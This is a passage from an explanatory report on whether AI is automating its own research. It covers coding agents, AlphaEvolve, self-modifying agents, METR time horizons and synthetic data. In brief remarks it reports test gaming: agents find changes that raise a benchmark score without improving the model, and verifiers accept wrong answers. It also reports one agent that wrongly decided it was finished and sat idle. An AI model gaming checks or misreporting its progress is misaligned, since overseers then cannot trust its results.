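| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation, but by less than half as much as training on conversation itself. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, didn't close the gap, reaching only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. However, the model trained only on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

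This suggests that labs could train open-ended skills directly if they had a good enough judge. Such a judge is easier to build for conversation, where a reward model can learn from a large collection of human preferences, than for research plans, whose value may not be clear for months. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a verifier can mark them. But picking the best of several research plans is easier than thinking of a good one.

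Skill can fail to carry over even to a harder version of the same task. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model short programs that transform strings of digits, and asked it to find several inputs that could have produced a given output. After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 90 percent on programs it had never seen, usually by reasoning through the steps in reverse. When the inputs and outputs had different lengths, which had not happened in training, it scored 6 percent. It mostly guessed whole strings instead of reasoning backwards, often until it ran out of space.

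Pang and Wang then retrained the model with an equal share of puzzles that had only one solution. These puzzles were not clearly harder, and they looked less like the final test, but training on them nearly doubled the model's use of backward reasoning and greatly improved its scores on the hardest version. So the choice of practice tasks can affect transfer as much as their number. The frontier labs train far larger models on a wider range of tasks, and may get better transfer than any of these experiments showed.

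### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that progress on checkable tasks is much evidence of progress on other tasks. They see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks", and criticise most evaluations of recursive self-improvement for measuring only performance on verifiable tasks.

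Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, to which Kapoor and Narayanan also contributed. Agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Agents showed a similar weakness in other fields. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the projects. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study of 936 papers by AI agents in which the contrast was milder. In blind comparisons, raters put the agents' papers above recent human preprints for rigour but below them for novelty and significance.

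These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing that would take repeated tests of open-ended work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. Anthropic's figures over time suggest the gap is shrinking. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76 percent in May 2026.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Anthropic counts a task as open-ended if nobody has specified the problem clearly or knows what the answer looks like. In its example of the crashing training jobs, the method wasn't specified, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. There is no such test for whether a research paper has succeeded. Anthropic also used Claude to judge the sessions, whereas human experts judged the two rejected papers.

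A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method that matched the measured gains of one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could measure every result, but they still needed a good idea, and each experiment was expensive.

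How much the gap matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 look for new methods. If skill at checkable tasks never carried over to other tasks, AI could still speed up much of the 800's work. But full recursive self-improvement would also require AI to replace the people who decide what to try.

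## How far has AI taken over coding and the tuning of AI training?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it beats skilled engineers at some narrow kinds of tuning. People still set the goals and design the checks. The largest speed-ups come from small test problems, while the best-documented saving in training a frontier model is about 1 percent.

### How a coding agent works

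A coding agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act on a computer. This software can be very simple. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

Suppose an engineer at a lab reports that the export button on a website doesn't work. The agent searches the code for the files that control the button and reads them. It then makes a change and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the change and tries again. Once the tests pass, it submits the change for review. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The change can be merged, or added to the company's shared code, only after that review.

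Three years ago, engineers copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors. Anthropic's agents now run the code themselves and can delegate hours of work to other agents.

### How much of the code, and how good is it?

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be an undercount, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and people didn't type all of the remaining lines either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, but *RSI Is the New AGI* says it includes code that models wrote jointly with people.

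An AI that writes 80 percent of the code may do less than 80 percent of the work, because the hardest part may be working out exactly what a change should do, which an engineer can do without typing any code. Some of the new code also does jobs that people would never have got round to. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

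The success rate of coding sessions is a better guide to how much an agent can do without help. Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude Code clearly completed the user's tasks and needed no correction. It sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, with open-ended problems as the hardest. These are the approximate rates in *RSI Is the New AGI*:

| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
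|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

The 76 percent figure is uncertain. The judge is Claude, so it may miss the same mistakes that the agent made, and a judge that reads only the session can't detect a bug that appears a month later. The mix of tasks also changes, and engineers may have learned which tasks to give Claude. But the rate on open-ended tasks roughly quadrupled in eight months, and these problems are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

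Code that works can still be hard for another engineer to understand and build on. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026, though not all agreed. The company expected it to be better than human code within the year. The staff's view comes from working with the code every day, not from a measurement.

### Code review becomes the bottleneck

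Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and its staff struggle to review it all. Amdahl's law limits how much faster AI can make the whole process, because the code still has to be reviewed. If a team spends 70 percent of its time writing code and 30 percent reviewing it, making the writing instantaneous would let it finish changes at most 3.3 times as fast. Reviewing might even take longer than before, since the person who submits a change may no longer know exactly how it works. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

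Automated review can take over part of the job. When Anthropic looked back at its past changes, it found that the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. That is valuable, because some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which would take up engineers' time. It also describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code, so the result doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the code. Claude could miss a bug in review for the same reason it made the mistake when writing the code.

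The extra code is also straining systems outside the labs. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

### Anthropic's speed test

Tuning training code suffers less from this bottleneck, because much of the reviewing can be done by timing the code and running correctness checks. Anthropic does this in its standard test, in which a model speeds up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A later model, Mythos 5, achieved a speed-up of 69.61 times on a task described the same way, according to the training company Data Science Dojo.

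Anthropic warns that this result does not mean it can train Claude 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. If a program spends 98 percent of its time on avoidable work, removing that work makes it 50 times as fast. A frontier lab's own training code has much less waste, because engineers have been tuning it for years. The hardware also differs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* points out that Anthropic's test uses a machine with ordinary processors. A frontier training run has to coordinate thousands of specialised chips.

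The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, since each one gets the same code and checks. The rise from 3 to 52 shows a large gain in skill within a year. The comparison with people is looser because the test doesn't measure how far a researcher could get in several weeks.

Claude does not change during the test. The skill helps to build the next Claude only when Anthropic uses it on code that matters for real models. Anthropic has reported one result closer to this, in which Claude Fable 5.1 made a set of kernels 2.5 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo. Kernels are small programs that carry out individual operations on AI chips, and training a large model runs them billions of times.

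### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has published a saving from the training of a real frontier model. Its system AlphaEvolve improves programs in a way that resembles selective breeding. A person first supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

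1. It picks some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs that work correctly go into the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

The system also keeps some variety in the database. Without it, the search could settle on one decent approach and never find a better one that starts from a lower score.

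According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important kernel in Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, Google had been using the rule for over a year, and it was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide.

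Such small savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are a slow route to recursive self-improvement. A lab would need 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve its training time. The saving in labour was larger. Google DeepMind said that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, it had found better cache policies, which decide what data a computer keeps for quick access. Similar work had taken people months. It had also made Google's database Spanner write 20 percent less extra data to storage. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was probably so much bigger than Gemini's because its code had more room for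 improvement.

The 2026 update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the savings have continued or levelled off. AlphaEvolve did not rewrite its own search procedure or the Gemini models inside it. More efficient training can lead to a better Gemini, which could help AlphaEvolve produce more inventive solutions. But each round of that loop requires an entire training run and many other people's work, and Google DeepMind has not published how much improvement one round produces.

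### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar cycle to the coding agent itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that each change would help, but Zhang and colleagues used a test of programming skill instead.

They began with the two-tool agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the process for 80 rounds. In each round the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested each new agent on 10 tasks at first, and the most promising agents on up to 200. It kept every new agent that could still edit code, including some that scored worse than their parents.

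The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes to the agent were ordinary engineering improvements. For example, it became able to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

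The changes also helped another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 percent on SWE-bench in the original agent and 59.5 percent in the improved one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement was recursive. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which better agents could also make modifications, kept improving for longer and finished higher. This is good evidence that the agents that were better at coding were also better at improving themselves. But the experiment covered only 80 rounds, and the researchers left open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

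The gain is less impressive given that the researchers deliberately started with a simple agent, so the system could improve by rediscovering features that human designers had already found. Its best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but fell short of the best commercial agents. The run took about two weeks.

The language model also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future version could rewrite its own training script to update the model, but they did not try this because training is so expensive. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, far above what this search achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

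The procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed as well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. An agent with a mediocre score can still be a good choice if its descendants do well.

### Karpathy's overnight experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent run experiments on a language model's training. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent changes the training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks whether the result improved. It keeps changes that help, discards the rest, and can repeat this overnight unattended. People guide the agent through a file of written instructions, but according to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List), Karpathy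 said that AI had written about 90 percent of his.

In the best-known run, an agent working on a 12-layer model tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, where they still helped. This check was important because labs have little use for changes that work only on tiny models.

Karpathy keeps a public record of how long his project nanochat takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The times below come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, except the last, which comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects.

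| Date in 2026 | Training time | Main change | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 hours | Starting point | — |
| February 2 | 2.91 hours | Less precise but faster arithmetic | Karpathy |
| February 5 | 2.76 hours | Larger batches of text | Karpathy |
| March 4 | 2.02 hours | Different training data | A contributor, with Karpathy |
| March 9 | 1.80 hours | Changes from autoresearch | AI agent |
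| March 14 | 1.65 hours | Further changes from autoresearch | AI agent |

The agent's first set of changes saved 11 percent, about twice as much as either of Karpathy's changes in February. The next set saved another 8 percent. But the new training data, which a person had spotted, saved 27 percent. Karpathy had already tried several other datasets without success.

According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, Karpathy found that the agent's gains from one session sometimes failed to appear in the next, and said "These things are fragile". An agent that tries hundreds of changes against the same test will also find some that raise the test score but do little to improve the model in general. To guard against this, Karpathy trained the larger model five times with the new recipe. The average score was well above GPT-2's.

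Autoresearch improved the recipe for training a small model, but it did not change the model behind the agent, and the small model was far too weak to replace that one. A frontier lab could make the process recursive by using such an agent to tune the training of the agent's successor, but each test at that scale would take far more computing than five minutes on one chip.

### Do the gains level off?

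Longer experiments give a better idea of how far this kind of tuning can go. Many of them use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the best AI models struggled to reproduce improvements people had already made, even with detailed hints. Wang (2026) reports that by June 2026 an agent system from the start-up Recursive had cut the record training time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

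In another version of the contest, entrants change mainly the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and try to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on this version for two weeks. They carried out about 10,000 training runs, and Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

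The agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they depended on people for new methods and picked up several from the contest's public entries during the experiment. When the company required them to use only original ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline. They also needed supervision. Staff intervened about 100 times, often just to check on the work, and in one session Claude sat idle for about 22 hours after deciding it had finished.

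In August, Prime Intellect repeated the exercise with 18 newer models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came next with 54 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent. These results are best cases, because the company usually started at least three runs for each model and continued only the most promising one.

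Almost every model found the same good ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before drawing conclusions, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier training recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result, even when their own bug had caused it.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and progress slowed. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, then needed more than a week to save another 284.

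## How much of AI research can AI do by itself?

AI can now carry out many experiments that a person has clearly specified, and it can sometimes work out its own approach to a goal if an automatic score measures its progress. It is much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic sees the same progression in its employees' careers. A new engineer fixes a fault that someone has pointed out, a more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter.

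### Running a specified experiment

The easiest version of this work is repeating research that people have already done. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce the findings. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But the code already existed, and the paper had reported the right answer.

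The work inside a lab is more varied. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its own coding agents in *The jagged frontier*. Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. This may be because checking a training run often means answering a narrow question from the logs, whereas inference code has to be both correct and fast across many chips.

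The agents are also expensive, so an experiment that takes almost none of a person's time can still cost a lot. Some researchers at OpenAI used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the basic curve is:

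P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the model succeeds half the time whatever β is. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of 12 hours describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish them much faster.

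By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The growth surprised specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

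By then the test was running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them would take a person.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models and warned that their abilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

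Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or 28. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which might affect the trend too.

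Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 came from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then did not.

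A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50. He used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best model on September 1 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours. The OpenAI and Google data implied horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes, so his estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. When he used the same models in both halves of the comparison, the METR-style horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long.

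Requiring 80 percent success explains part of this. If a quarter of real tasks fail because they are impossible or badly described, a model can't reach 80 percent even on very short ones. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, so their 50 percent horizon on real work is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes, which is still far less than a working week.

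### Finding a way to a given goal

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude can design its own approach comes from a project it published in April 2026. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In an experiment, the weaker model can stand in for those people.

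The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The researchers measured success against two reference points. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

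Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong one could get 80 percent. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

People only chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again.

| | Two human researchers | Claude agents |
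|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap recovered | About 23% | 97% |
| Time | About a week | 800 hours, added up across agents |
| Compute cost | — | About $18,000 |

The agents worked about ten times as long as the researchers, since two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours between them. So the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher, and the researchers might have closed much more of the gap in ten weeks. But agents can work in parallel, and at about $22.50 of compute per hour they probably cost less than the researchers would have for the same time. A lab that wants an answer soon could reasonably prefer agents.

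The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind Anthropic sells. Hundreds of hours of trial and error aimed at raising one score can produce methods that suit one set-up and work less well elsewhere.

This project also differs from the problem it stands for because the agents could measure their progress against known answers. People supervising a model that knows more than they do would not have those answers, so they could not produce this score. The experiment is strong evidence that Claude can invent and test approaches when progress is measurable, but weaker evidence about supervision itself.

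Sakana AI has tried to automate research that has no single score to aim for. Its AI Scientist, first released in 2024, comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper. In 2025 the company submitted three papers from a later version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI then withdrew it as planned. This was a real milestone because the system had produced the whole paper, but Sakana AI's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch, so people still supplied some of the judgement. Workshops also accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and the company thought none of the three met the main conference's standard.

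In a comparable task in METR's November update, newer models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The goal was clear, as it was in Anthropic's project, but the models had no automatic score they could use to see which designs were getting better. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, another task that calls for judgement.

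### Can AI pick a better next step than a researcher?

Most decisions in research are smaller than choosing a problem. For example, when a training run keeps crashing, the researcher has to decide whether to look at the data, the settings or the machines. To test whether Claude could make such decisions, Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations.

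The company found 129 moments at which the researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64 percent of the time.

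These figures come from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because its researchers had made a poor choice, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better. Claude could beat the human choice in most of these cases and still have worse judgement than the researchers overall.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had already been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Selecting these moments biases the result against the models, since a strong step leaves little room for improvement. The low rate also suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes.

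The two results give a rough idea of what it would take for Mythos Preview to be the better guide overall. Imagine that every decision belongs to one of the two groups, and let d be the share at which the researcher strays. The model wins more than half the time if

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) > 0.5

which requires d to be above about 0.68. The researchers would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, but it is unlikely that Anthropic's researchers stray that often.

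Claude can still be useful as a second opinion despite a poor overall record. But researchers rarely know when they are about to take a detour, so they would have to recognise that Claude's suggestion was better, and the test did not measure whether they could. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but could only estimate what would have happened if someone had followed Claude's advice.

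The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. The win rate rose from 51 to 64 percent in roughly five months, a gain of about 17 wins. Anthropic calls this an early signal that AI is getting better at the judgement calls research depends on, which seems fair for a modest gain on a small sample.

### How much of its own research has Anthropic automated?

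In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of a lab's everyday research AI has taken over, something individual experiments don't show. The index appears in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of compute.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) compares it to the levels used for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At the next levels, it assists a person, then collaborates with one. At AL4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. At AL5 it works entirely by itself.

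To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

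The share of tasks led by Claude jumped from under 1 to 26 percent, but the underlying change may have been more gradual. A task counts as led by Claude only once people do nothing but supervise. If Claude had been doing slightly more of hundreds of tasks every month, many could have reached that point at about the same time. The sample may also include work that Anthropic takes on only because Claude makes it cheap, which would raise Claude's share without replacing anything people used to do.

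Another problem is that both the agent and the rater are Claude. The rater might mistake a confidently written record for evidence that the agent needed little help, and the records may leave out a conversation in which an engineer worked out what to ask for. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, who are meant to monitor figures like these. That would help, but it would be better for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

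Even an accurate index would not measure how much the work left to people matters. If Claude led 95 percent of the tasks and people decided which tasks to do, the index would be close to its maximum, but people would still control the direction of the research.

### Is judgement what counts?

Anthropic argues that AI could drive most progress even without good research judgement. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from incremental work that Claude already does well. On this view, the speed of research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results.

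In the more cautious version of Anthropic's argument, people still set the direction, which takes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 percent and Claude did everything else instantly, the time people need for decisions would limit a project to 20 times its current speed. The real limit would be lower, because experiments take time to run. But this version only requires Claude to keep improving at things it already does well. Acceleration has already begun while people still choose the goals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

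The objection is that the few decisions left to people may be the ones that matter most. This becomes more serious when compute is scarce. Suppose a lab has enough compute to run 100 large experiments a month. If one in five is worthwhile with good judgement and one in 20 with poor judgement, the lab gets 20 useful results or five. Agents that write the code instantly don't change those numbers, but they make the choice of experiments more important because little else then affects how many useful results the lab gets.

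Incremental research also involves more judgement than Anthropic's description suggests. When an experiment fails, someone has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug. In Prime Intellect's August contest, the best models were much better at this than weaker ones. So at least some of this judgement improves as models do, which supports Anthropic's position.

But much of AI research lies between fixing what breaks and inventing the Transformer. The agents that Owen and Bye tested, like those in Prime Intellect's earlier contest, did poorly when they needed a moderately new idea. If progress depends on a steady supply of such ideas, people would still have a lot to do even if agents were excellent at tuning.

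Many attempts can sometimes make up for weak judgement. That may be how the Claude agents recovered 97 percent of the gap in the supervision experiment. They could test many ideas and use the score to identify the ones that worked, so they did not need to know in advance which would. This strategy is far less practical when each test is a full-scale training run. Labs do use small experiments to choose what to try at full scale, but someone has to judge which small results to trust, and the agents' own result did not carry over cleanly.

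Judgement might also be an ordinary skill that models acquire late. Anthropic points out that AI systems once failed to explain why a joke was funny or to work out what another person was thinking, and then learned to do both. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people have written much more about jokes and each other's thoughts than about experiments they decided not to run. A lab's own records could fill part of this gap. A model might learn to make better decisions from thousands of research sessions, each with a decision and its eventual outcome.

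For now, Anthropic's staff have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. More agents that generate ideas would lengthen the list, and someone would still have to decide which items should get compute.

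## What role does synthetic data play?

A model could practise on a lab's records of past decisions, but it can generate far more data itself. This synthetic data lets the training loop continue, and it works well where a reliable verifier can pick out the good attempts. OpenAI trained GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra partly on data from earlier models, but it hasn't published how much.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

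Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of programming problem 20 percent of the time. It tries each problem eight times, and a set of tests checks every attempt. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

So the lab gets working solutions to about 83 percent of the problems without anyone having to write them. It then trains the model on those solutions, which makes similar answers more likely. If the success rate per try rises to 40 percent, eight tries produce a solution 98 percent of the time, and the model may start to solve some harder problems that it used to fail every time. The lab can then repeat the process.

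Real tests let some wrong answers through. Suppose a lab's tests pass every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the model solves a kind of problem 20 percent of the time, 100 attempts produce 20 right answers and four wrong ones that pass, so about 83 percent of the accepted data is right. On a harder kind of problem, which the model solves 1 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so only about 17 percent of the accepted data is right.

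If s is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, then:

share of accepted data that is right = s / (s + (1 − s)f)

| Solve rate | Chance of a success in eight tries | Accepted data that is right, if 5% of wrong answers pass | The same, if 0.5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 17% |

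A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones. If the solve rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the verifier's error rate has to fall by about the same factor to keep the data equally clean. Extra attempts don't help, because they increase right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

More training doesn't help either. Suppose training works perfectly, so that the model gives only answers the verifier accepts, in the same proportions as before. The model now passes the tests every time in both examples, but only 83 percent of its answers are right in the first and 17 percent in the second. Because every attempt gets the same score, further training with this verifier can't make the model more accurate.

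A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two such checks that each pass 5 percent of wrong answers would together pass 0.25 percent, and at a 1 percent solve rate about 80 percent of the accepted data would be right. But two AI judges trained on similar text will often miss the same errors. Programs that check formal proofs almost never accept a wrong one, which is partly why researchers expect the training loop to go furthest in areas like mathematics and code.

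### From self-play to self-set problems

AlphaZero had a perfect verifier because the rules of chess determine who has won. Language models needed another way to check their outputs. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, in which a model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers. The researchers then trained the model only on the reasoning that led to right answers.

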